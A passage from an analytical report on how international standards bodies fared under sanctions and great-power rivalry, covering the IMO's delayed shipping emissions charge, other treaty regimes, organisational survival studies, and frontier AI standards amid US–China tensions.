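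If the rule is adopted in October 2027, it would enter into force sixteen months later, in early 2029, and the first full year of compliance would probably be 2030. This is why some reports give 2029 as the new date and others 2030. Under the original timetable, the rule would have taken effect in 2027, with ships starting to comply in 2028. The original framework can still formally be adopted, though Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, considers that increasingly unlikely.

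### Cost, taxation and the scope of MARPOL

The United States objects first that mandatory payments would make transport more expensive and that consumers would pay in the end. In its October 2025 statement it said that shipping costs could rise by 10 per cent or more. That is high for the first year, when the payment in the example above would add about 7 per cent if fuel is half of a ship's running costs. By 2035 the increase for the same ship, if it still burned oil, could be well above 10 per cent. But freight is usually a small part of a product's retail price, so most consumer prices would rise by much less. The effect would be larger for cheap bulk goods such as grain, and for remote islands.

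Opponents also call the charge a global tax, because a fund run through an international agency would collect billions of dollars a year at a rate no national parliament had set. Supporters answer that a ship can avoid the charge by changing its fuel, and that governments would set the rate as parties to the treaty. The second point is less reassuring to a government that loses the vote. It could opt out of the amendment, but parties to MARPOL must not treat the ships of non-parties more favourably than others, so an American ship would still have to comply when it called at a European port. Because opting out would not protect its shipowners, the United States had a strong reason to stop the rule for everyone.

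In November 2026, several delegations argued that mandatory contributions fall outside Annex VI altogether (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026)). If they are right, the payments would need a new annex or a new treaty, which governments would have to accept expressly. The nearest precedent is from 2011, when the parties put energy efficiency rules for new ships into Annex VI by 49 votes to 5, with China and Saudi Arabia among the opponents. That vote established that the annex can cover greenhouse gases, but the rules did not require anyone to pay into a fund. The text of MARPOL does not settle the matter, and in practice the majority will probably decide what the annex can cover.

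The US proposal is a voluntary reward scheme whose eligible fuels would include liquefied natural gas (LNG), a fossil fuel, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. Without compulsory payments, the scheme would need another source of money for the rewards.

Supporters of the charge think delaying it will do more harm than the charge itself. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, argues in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has exposed the danger of depending on oil, and that owners are ordering ships that will burn it for decades. Much of the industry also wants a single global rule. A coalition of 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on one before the December meeting, because the likely alternative is a different charge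 in each region. The EU already makes ships pay for emissions on voyages to its ports. But some shipowners who had invested heavily in LNG ships sided with the opponents, according to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again*.

Tuvalu has threatened to take the matter to the International Court of Justice or the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In 2024 the tribunal advised that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, which helped Tuvalu's case. A court could find that governments are not doing enough, but it could not adopt the framework for them.

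### How much of the delay did the threats cause?

The threats probably decided the October 2025 vote to delay the rules. The motion passed by eight votes, so it would have failed if five of the 57 governments that supported it had voted against it. The text of the rules had not changed since April, and the energy crisis that followed the fighting around Hormuz had not yet begun. It is very likely that the prospect of American port fees or visa limits influenced at least five of the 57.

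UCL's researchers called American and Saudi pressure central but not the full explanation (India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*). China, already in a trade dispute with the United States, had less reason than a small country to give way to a threat over shipping, and may simply have wanted better terms. A vote for delay was also easier to defend at home than a vote against climate rules, and some governments that approved a draft for circulation in April may never have been firmly committed to it. Diplomats rarely say publicly that they changed a vote under pressure, so nobody can count exactly how many did.

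The framework might not have passed even if the motion had failed. With 49 votes in favour, it could have been adopted only if no more than 24 countries voted against it. Many of the 57 countries that backed the motion would have had to abstain or change sides again.

The threats explain less of the second delay. By 2026 energy security had become a higher priority for many governments, and Dominguez said the situation was "not the same as it was 18 months ago". Governments that wanted a charge disagreed about whether ships should pay into a fund or invest directly. Once they had decided to change the text substantially, the six-month circulation rule made adoption in December impossible. But some of this disagreement exists only because the October vote gave opponents another year. US pressure also continued. The Maritime Executive, citing the Financial Times, reports that the head of the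 US Federal Maritime Commission threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the charge.

The United States does not seem to have carried out any of its 2025 threats against a country because of its position at the IMO. It did not need to, because the threats had worked and repeating them cost very little. By contrast, Western governments bore the cost of their sanctions on Russia for years.

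### What happened to the IMO's other rules

The October 2025 adjournment also delayed a rule unrelated to carbon pricing. According to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*, the same session was due to adopt an emission control area for the North-East Atlantic. Ships in such an area must burn fuel with no more than 0.10 per cent sulphur and meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides. The area covers waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coasts of eight countries and territories, from Greenland to Portugal.

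The committee adopted it about six months later, at its session in April and May 2026. It will enter into force in September 2027 and take effect a year later. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Adopts World’s Largest Emission Control Area and Other Issues at MPEC* refers to "stalling tactics" at that meeting. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) records that the committee still approved amendments to the treaty on ballast water, which can carry invasive species between oceans. It also agreed to write a mandatory code for shipping plastic pellets and a binding agreement on the organisms that grow on ships' hulls.

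The IMO also continued to make safety rules. In June 2025, between the two votes on the framework, its safety committee adopted stricter SOLAS requirements, effective from 2028, for the ladders that pilots use to board ships. The Legal Committee's guidelines on ship registration also came after the American threats.

Even some climate rules passed. The April 2025 session that approved the framework also tightened the carbon intensity ratings for 2027 to 2030, which grade ships by their emissions relative to the work they do (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025)). It also adopted new tests for engines that emit nitrogen oxides. Engine makers must now declare any device that changes the emission controls in special conditions, and an undeclared device counts as a way of cheating the test. The resolution used the ordinary tacit acceptance procedure,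 and objections are due by 1 September 2026.

Many of these rules also cost shipowners money. In the new Atlantic area, for example, owners will have to buy low-sulphur fuel, which is more expensive than ordinary fuel oil. But they will pay their fuel suppliers, and no international fund will collect or distribute the money. The US government was also familiar with the rule, having had a similar emission control area along its own coasts since 2012.

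## What kept some standards working and what stopped others

Over a few months in 2025 and 2026, the same governments at the same agency shelved a charge on ships' emissions and adopted stricter rules on pilot ladders and sulphur. Durability varies within a body as well as between bodies, so the table rates each case separately on the five tests. Several ratings are matters of judgement, especially in the last two columns.

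| Case | Members stay | Rules still made | Information exchanged | Rules followed | Compliance checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution convention in the 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the targets were easy | Yes, by measurement |
| Montreal Protocol since 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, with two large breaches that ended | Yes, by measurement |
| ISO and IEC after 2022 | Yes | Yes, with Russian-led work on hold at first | Yes | Unclear in Russia | Less in Russia |
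| Mobile standards after the Huawei listing | Yes | Yes | Partly, as some Americans held back | Yes | No clear evidence |
| Ship safety rules after 2022 | Yes | Yes | Partly, with many false flags | Split | Split |
| Aviation rules in Russia after 2022 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, with double registration | Partly |
| Aviation rules in Iran under embargo | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly |
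| Arctic Council after 2022 | Yes | Stopped, then partly resumed | Partly | Few rules to follow | Few rules to check |
| Wassenaar lists after 2022 | Yes | Routine updates only | Yes | Left to each member | Left to each member |
| Shipping emissions charge, 2025–2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Not in force | Not in force |

No government left any of these bodies because of the crisis. The outright exclusions came from private or regional organisations, such as the association of classification societies, which expelled the Russian Register. Membership is therefore a poor predictor of results on the other four tests.

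Rule-making stopped or stalled at the Arctic Council, at Wassenaar and over shipping emissions. Elsewhere in shipping, and in aviation, members kept adopting rules, but compliance split. No case clearly failed in both ways, partly because the Arctic Council has few rules to break and the emissions charge never took effect, and partly because the two failures had different causes. Rule-making stopped when governments objected, stayed away or threatened others. Compliance split mainly because sanctions cut off the insurers, surveyors, lessors and parts suppliers that ships and aircraft depended on, and Russia kept operating without them.

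### How often international organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) lists 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed. Successors replaced 61 of these, so the work sometimes continued after the organisation ended.

She estimated what raises or lowers this risk with a Cox proportional hazards model. The model gives the risk that an organisation dies at age *t*, if it has survived until then, as

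*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × exp(*β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline risk at that age, each *x* is a characteristic such as the number of members, and each *β* is the estimated effect of that characteristic. For technical and scientific organisations *β* is −0.507. Since exp(−0.507) is 0.60, their risk is about 40 per cent lower than that of otherwise similar economic organisations. Ten extra members are associated with a risk about 27 per cent lower, but successful organisations also attract members, so size may be as much a result of success as a cause of it.

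Of the 47 organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War, 16 closed during the war or in the decade after the peace settlement. These included only 2 of the 19 technical bodies, compared with 14 of the other 28. The ITU, which had begun as a telegraph union, survived. One of the two technical bodies that closed was a twelve-year-old secretariat with nine members that standardised the names of medicines. Its work stopped when the war restricted travel and funding.

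*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) studied a sample of 150 organisations and found that secretariat size mattered most for their survival. In its model for 1945–2014, organisations with more than 50 staff had a risk of death about 90 per cent lower than smaller ones. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations. Flexible treaty terms, such as amendment and withdrawal clauses, made no significant difference.

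The effect of staff size may be smaller than it looks. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed these as small where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, which could exaggerate the link between small size and failure. Governments also give more staff to organisations they already value. Still, staff could plausibly help an organisation survive. In *The Survival of International Organizations*, Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues (2025) find that officials' ability to respond to a threat to their organisation depends on its leadership, structure and outside networks.

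The two studies' findings on war seem to conflict. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that deaths of organisations cluster in periods of upheaval. About 29 per cent of existing organisations died in the 1940s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of armed conflict between members, but this does not show that organisations are safe when their members fight. Their main model starts in 1945, so it leaves out the world wars. Its estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about a third of the normal risk of death to more than two and a half times that risk.

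An organisation's death is also a very late sign of trouble. Both studies count an inactive organisation as dead only after about ten years, so one that stopped meeting in 2022 would not count as dead until about 2032. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, uses a finer scale for international economic organisations since 1950. She calls an organisation alive if it meets at least once a year and makes some progress towards its goals, and a "zombie" if it keeps operating but achieves little. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. A count of deaths would leave out the zombies, which are most of the troubled organisations in her sample, and every case in the table.

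ISO and the IEC fall outside these datasets because their members are not states. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *The International Organization for Standardization*, drew on eleven interviews with current and former ISO officials and found that no crisis had truly threatened ISO's survival. Officials have an interest in saying so, and the crisis the study examines most closely is the arrival of newly independent countries in the 1950s, not a war or sanctions. ISO's predecessor ceased to exist during the Second World War, although ISO took over many of its statutes and procedures.

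### Access to markets and ports

Firms follow a rule more reliably if they would lose customers by breaking it. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked this way, and ordinary shipowners keep their certificates up to date because ports and insurers ask for them.

Sanctions can remove this incentive. Once the EU has banned a tanker from its ports and cut it off from European insurance, the owner has little reason to keep papers that a European inspector would accept, and the oil can still go to China or India. Russia's re-registered aircraft likewise lost access to much of the world, but some countries still admitted them.

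The oil price cap preserved shipowners' incentive to comply, because those who did could keep Western insurance. Under a conditional restriction like this, a firm that breaks the rules risks losing a benefit that a complete ban would already have withdrawn.

A country with a large market can also use access to that market to oppose a rule, as the United States did when it threatened port fees over the emissions charge.

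### Interoperability

Standards that let equipment connect have held up well. Britain removed Huawei's equipment but kept the 5G standard, and electricity engineers in post-Soviet countries still base their standards on IEC texts. A firm that stopped using such a standard would harm itself even if nobody punished it.

Two older cases suggest that interoperability is not a general safeguard. In the 1960s Europe split between two colour television systems. Almost nobody owned a colour set yet, so governments could choose separately with little disruption. The second case is the conference that had standardised European railway equipment since 1882. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that it formally survived the First World War but was deadlocked after 1914, because France and Germany both wanted to control it and armies moved by rail. Trains could still cross borders using the old specifications.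 Interoperability seems to protect a standard already in use much better than it protects the committee that is supposed to update it.

It also does little to protect safety and pollution rules, because a tanker with worn-out steering can load at the same terminal as a sound one.

### Legal exemptions for technical work

American engineers stayed on ISO committees with Iranians and Russians because of US Treasury guidance, and the Commerce Department later wrote an exemption for standards work with Huawei. Both cases suggest that standards work can continue under sanctions if the government imposing them allows it, although permission came slowly in Huawei's case and cautious companies held back in the meantime.

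The scope of these exemptions, and of the EU's 2022 exception for aviation, explains much of the table. Governments exempted the writing of rules from sanctions, but not most of the work needed to comply with them.

### Decisions that do not need every member

The Wassenaar Arrangement needs every member's consent to add controls, and it has added none on quantum computers or advanced chips. IMO members can outvote objectors and have kept amending the organization's safety rules, including those for the Arctic. The Montreal Protocol's members can also tighten limits by majority.

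Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with majority voting were more likely to die in their first years than those that needed consensus, but less likely to die after roughly a decade. This may be because stable coalitions take time to form. Of the 60 organisations in the sample with majority voting, 12 died, at an average age of 15.

The emissions charge is the main evidence against relying on majority voting to protect standards, because a few changed votes were enough to delay it. A high threshold makes a rule easier to block. If 100 governments vote and a rule needs two-thirds, opponents need only 34 votes to stop it.

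Consensus had one advantage in the Arctic. Because the other seven governments could not expel Russia, they did not have to readmit it when they wanted to resume work. The same rule has kept the Wassenaar Arrangement together while its control lists fall behind in the most sensitive fields. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, in *How Private Rule-Makers Evolve through Crises*, warn that resilience can also mean resistance to change, and this describes Wassenaar well.

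### Independent measurement

Independent measurement has the strongest single example in its favour, since CFC-11 emissions from China fell soon after scientists detected them. But measurement could not make the weak sulphur rules stricter.

Measurement also depends on where the evidence is available. Gases drift across borders and can be measured from other countries, but permafrost data stay in Siberia, and the condition of an aircraft engine is known mainly to the mechanics who open it. IMO's permanent ship numbers identify a tanker but do not show whether its hull is sound.

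### Money for compliance

The Montreal Protocol is the only proper test of whether money can secure compliance. Russia accepted the money in the 1990s, when it wanted Western goodwill and its CFC plants were worth little. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has withheld money from the Arctic Council, and at the IMO the proposed fund was one of the main reasons for opposition. Money can secure compliance when relations are tolerable and the cost is small, but there is no evidence that it works between openly hostile states.

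### Private enforcers

Classification societies and insurers make most of the world's ships meet technical standards, and they can act faster than many flag states. Sanctions also affect them before the rest of the system, because private enforcers have to obey the law of their home countries, however neutral their technical work is.

In 2022 governments had the will and authority to impose sanctions, and private bodies mostly did as they were told or went further. This is nearly the opposite of what some research on private regulation might suggest. The project behind *How Private Rule-Makers Evolve through Crises* starts from the hypothesis that private bodies aggressively seek more power just after a crisis, while states are struggling. The hypothesis may hold for other crises, such as a banking crash or a food scandal, but it is a bad guide to sanctions.

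### Distance from contested subjects

In the 1940s, the political scientist David Mitrany developed functionalism, the theory that cooperation between states lasts longest on practical tasks with clear benefits and little political importance. The lower death rate that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found for technical bodies fits this theory. So do recent decisions at the IMO, where members adopted rules on pilot ladders but not a global charge, and at Wassenaar, where members could still agree on parachutes and cameras.

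Functionalism explains cases less well where a technical subject became politically important, which can happen quickly and for reasons unrelated to the subject. The railway conference dealt with rolling stock, which became a military matter when war began. The Arctic Council excluded military security from its work, but its members still stopped meeting over an invasion far from the Arctic. Political interest can also help cooperation, as it did when Moscow chose acid rain as a subject for diplomatic reasons and this helped to produce a treaty.

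The theory also does not easily explain the Montreal Protocol, which closed factories and restricted trade but lasted better than many forums that required less. Functionalists could answer that substitutes made its benefits unusually clear. That is probably right, but it would mean that the protocol lasted because of its benefits and did not need to be politically unimportant.

### The US withdrawals of January 2026

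On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 organisations, made up of 35 outside the UN and 31 UN bodies. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), shows which technical bodies a government hostile to many international organisations would give up.

| Technical or scientific bodies on the list | Bodies not on the list |
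|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | ITU |
| International Lead and Zinc Study Group | ICAO |
| International Cotton Advisory Committee | IMO |
| International Tropical Timber Organization | World Meteorological Organization |
| Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| The agreement through which governments share information on piracy in Asia | UN Environment Programme |

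The order also covers four of the UN's five regional commissions, leaving out the Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the air pollution convention. ISO was never eligible for inclusion, because the review covered only intergovernmental organisations and a private institute holds the American seat in ISO.

Dealing with a technical subject was clearly not enough to keep a body off the list. How much the United States would lose by leaving seems to explain more. American airlines and telephone companies would still have to follow ICAO and ITU standards abroad, but their government would have less say in writing them. Few American firms would lose customers if the United States left a study group on zinc. The UN Environment Programme is a poor fit for this explanation because it stayed off the list, even though leaving it would not obviously close any market to American firms.

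The official reasons are too general to settle the point. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) said that the 66 organisations no longer served American interests. According to the American Society of International Law, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or at odds with US interests. The Jerusalem Post reported that he also complained of "climate orthodoxy" and of organisations that constrain American sovereignty. The order gives no reason for any individual body. It also says that the president's review is still under way, so bodies not on the list may yet be added.

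*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examined 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that a withdrawal does not, on average, raise the risk that an organisation dies. The exit of a founding member does raise that risk, but the exit of an economically powerful member is associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members unite, or reform the organisation to win the departing member back. For organisations in which the United States is both a founder and a powerful member, these findings give opposite predictions about the effect of a US withdrawal.

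At least one body on the list, the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, is in more obvious danger. Its only members are Canada, Mexico and the United States, and the usual datasets count an organisation with fewer than three members as dead. The practical effect on many of the others is hard to measure because the United States had already begun to disengage from some of them, as Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) points out.

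The United States stayed in the IMO, where it could propose changes to the emissions charge and to the procedure for adopting it. Its continued membership probably harmed the charge more than leaving would have.

### Three rival explanations

Researchers may mostly study the regimes that survived. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes this complaint about the large literature on NATO, which rarely compares it with alliances that dissolved. The table has the same problem, because every body in it still exists and most are famous. Its failures help explain why a body stops making rules or loses control of compliance, but not why one disappears. Forgotten bodies like the secretariat for medicine names are better evidence on that. Fame doesn't guarantee survival either, since *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815.

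Another possibility is that great powers keep the rules that already suit them, and the design of the regime hardly matters. Gray cites earlier research arguing that states join organisations that require only what they would have done anyway. The sulphur protocol seems to fit this pattern closely, and DuPont's interest in substitutes made the Montreal Protocol easier for Washington. The Commerce Department's exemption for Huawei was meant to protect American influence.

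This explanation is difficult to refute, because anything a government does can be called its interest afterwards. It also overlaps with several of the mechanisms, because trade restrictions, payments and publicity change what is in a government's interest. They seem to have done so for Russia's CFC plants and China's illegal foam makers. But neither industry mattered much to its government, and none of the cases shows a great power giving up something it considered strategically important because a shared standard required it.

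Finally, some standards may have kept working more because the sanctioned country had only a small role in them than because they were strong. Russia had little part in ISO or in classifying the world's ships, so other members could carry on without it. The damage was greater where Russia mattered more, as in the oil trade and Arctic climate data.

A dispute between the leading producers of a technology could be much harder to contain, because each side might have enough customers to support its own standard. The evidence is thin and mixed. Europe split between two television standards when France and West Germany each had a system to sell. Mobile standards have held together despite the restrictions on Huawei, but in that case the United States had no rival standard ready and Huawei stayed in the standards bodies.

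## International standards for frontier AI under US–China rivalry

The United States and China lead in frontier AI, so a serious dispute between them would test AI standards more severely than Russia's isolation has tested those for electrical equipment. So far, the two countries have little cooperation on AI standards that a dispute could disrupt. Both belong to the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a bilateral dialogue. But China has never belonged to the network of national institutes that tests advanced models, and the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI.

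### The ISO and IEC committee on AI

ISO and the IEC created their joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. About 40 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, draft and vote on its standards, and more than 20 others observe. ANSI, the American member of ISO, runs the secretariat. The committee's first chair, the American engineer Wael Diab, was a senior director at Huawei when he took the post. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018.

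Its main standards include:

- ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which defines the basic terms of AI
- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), which gives guidance on managing AI risks
- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems
- ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), which describes ways to reduce unwanted bias

Most of the work on international AI standards came after the US government put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List in 2019, and some of it came after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An export exemption for standards work allows American engineers to discuss drafts with listed companies such as SenseTime. China and Russia both adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024. Russia has little influence on the committee that wrote it, but its adoption of the standard two years into the war is a sign that sanctions have not cut the country off from international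 AI standards.

These standards require little of a frontier developer. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company writes an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, chooses controls and audits itself, and an outside certifier can confirm that it does this. The company decides how much risk to accept. The standard includes no test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and no capability level at which a developer must stop. A certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but a buyer can learn very little from it about a particular model. The committee has also published a report on functional safety, but it covers AI in equipment such as industrial machinery.

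SC 42 has therefore survived several years of rivalry without having to ask Washington or Beijing for anything that either considers strategically important.

### What standards experts think

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts about what bodies like SC 42 can do for advanced AI. They chose people with different interests, including committee members, staff of competing organisations, and the governments and companies that use standards. One interviewee warned that some standards-makers see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

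The interviewees respected the traditional standards bodies for their procedures, reputation and broad membership, but said that few companies adopt international AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception, and its early users include the AI developer Anthropic. The interviewees also saw problems with participation, questions that depend on values, and the speed and complexity of the technology.

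Getting firms to adopt AI standards is difficult because of what most of these standards cover. Firms readily adopt standards that connect products, but Roberts and Ziosi note that AI models from different companies have relatively little need to connect. Most AI standards therefore deal with safety, ethics or differences between national laws, and firms usually need outside pressure to follow safety and ethics standards. In some industries, a few large buyers apply that pressure by requiring certificates from their suppliers, but AI companies sell to so many sectors that no small group of buyers has that much power.

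European law may give companies a stronger reason to follow international AI standards. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the EU's AI Act, and companies that follow them will be legally presumed to comply with the act. Many of these standards draw on ISO and IEC texts, so some of SC 42's work could acquire legal force in Europe, including for American and Chinese companies that sell there.

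Roberts and Ziosi propose that the traditional standards bodies, ISO, the IEC and the ITU, handle "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand fairly well, while faster organisations write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems at the frontier. The traditional bodies would work formally with these organisations so that governments and companies could not shop around for the forum with the weakest rules. Possible partners include the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group), the engineering consortium MLCommons and national AI safety institutes, all of which already publish documents that resemble standards.

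The proposal rests on a case study of bias in language models, which Roberts and Ziosi do not claim is representative. Governments disagree about fairness, and anti-discrimination law varies by country. Governments would probably agree more easily that a model should not explain how to make a nerve agent. But a good test for that ability may contain information that no government wants to share. The legal exemptions for standards work largely depend on openness, so they may not cover the most important frontier tests, which might have to stay secret.

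The division of labour would also have a political drawback that matters in a crisis. The traditional bodies include China and Russia, while the faster partners are mostly Western or private. If the partners took over standards for the newest risks, the United States and China would share standards for settled matters but have separate ones for the problems most likely to cause an accident.

### The network of safety institutes

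Ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. The network first met in San Francisco that November. By then Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not members. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

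The network's joint tests have mostly been about testing methods. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether separate teams would get comparable results. In the second, members put harmful requests to two models in ten languages and found the safeguards somewhat less reliable outside English. Mandarin was one of the ten, though no Chinese institute took part. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, for risks of fraud, leaks of private data and cyberattacks. These tests are useful groundwork for a technical standard, since two laboratories cannot enforce a limit if they measure the same model differently. But no developer has to submit a model to the network or change one because of its findings.

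The network's hardest test so far was the change of government in the United States. The second Trump administration was hostile to the language of AI safety, and in June 2025 it renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten members stayed, and Britain became the coordinator. The narrower focus on measurement probably made it easier for the United States to remain, but the network now has less of a mandate to judge which results are cause for concern.

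China had no comparable national institute when the network began. In February 2025 several Chinese organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it has not joined the network. Joining would be awkward for both sides because the American centre's duties include assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found models from China's DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but Chinese officials are unlikely to regard the centre as neutral.

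### The UN panel and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research but may not recommend particular policies, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

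The vote showed that Washington could not block the panel. The members, who include two Americans and two Chinese, serve as individuals, so a government cannot end their work by recalling a delegation. They still depend on what companies choose to publish, and the leading American companies have no duty to give them information.

China supports the UN's work but also wants a new body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. China says it would be open to all and would give developing countries more access to AI. It could also write standards, though it does not appear to have issued any. It would probably have the same weakness as the institute network, since the United States has little reason to join an organisation that China designed and would host.

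Each government accuses the other of building a bloc. In November 2026, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The spokesperson replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that states should not form closed circles or divide along ideological lines, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

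### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they held no second round under President Biden. They discussed AI again in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks.

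Days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They described the dialogue differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, instead described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "artificial intelligence", with the next round in November.

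The difference in wording may affect what the talks cover. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but the name suggests talks about the most powerful systems. A dialogue on risks and benefits leaves room for China to bring up its access to American chips.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the closest the two countries have come to joint work on frontier standards. He also described the incident channel as a direct way for them to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither government appears to have published what counts as serious, who would answer a warning or how quickly, and there is no public record of either side using the channel.

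On 16 November, before the next round, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

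It is unclear what that meeting produced. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they were, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails, and at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". An understanding that depends this heavily on one leader's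 current view could disappear quickly.

It is not clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced since then that it happened. This silence is only weak evidence of a missed deadline, because these governments do not always publicise their meetings at once. Their new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry disclosed this on the 19th, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders also discussed AI in Shenzhen, which could count as an exchange but was not the working-level round both governments had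 promised.

Placing the AI dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior officials who meet often, but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How the five tests apply

| Body | Members stay | Rules still made | Information exchanged | Rules followed | Compliance checked |
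|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on open technical matters | Unclear | Partly, by private certifiers |
| Safety institute network | Yes, but China never joined | Shared test methods only | Yes, among members | No rules to follow | No rules to check |
| UN panel and dialogue | Yes, despite US opposition | None, by design | Depends on published evidence | No rules to follow | No rules to check |
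| China's proposed AI organisation | Too early to judge | None known | Too early to judge | No rules to follow | No rules to check |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Yes, so far | Only an unwritten military understanding | Yes in September, unclear since | Unknown | No known arrangement |

Only SC 42 has both a set of rules and several years of experience under political strain. Roberts and Ziosi point out that there is no public data on who has adopted which standard, so nobody can say how well companies follow SC 42's rules. Its certification is also vulnerable to sanctions because private firms issue the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A Western certifier might suddenly have to drop a Chinese developer, as Western classification societies dropped Russian ships in 2022. Chinese certifiers could take over, but American customers might not trust their certificates.

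### Deadlock or convergence

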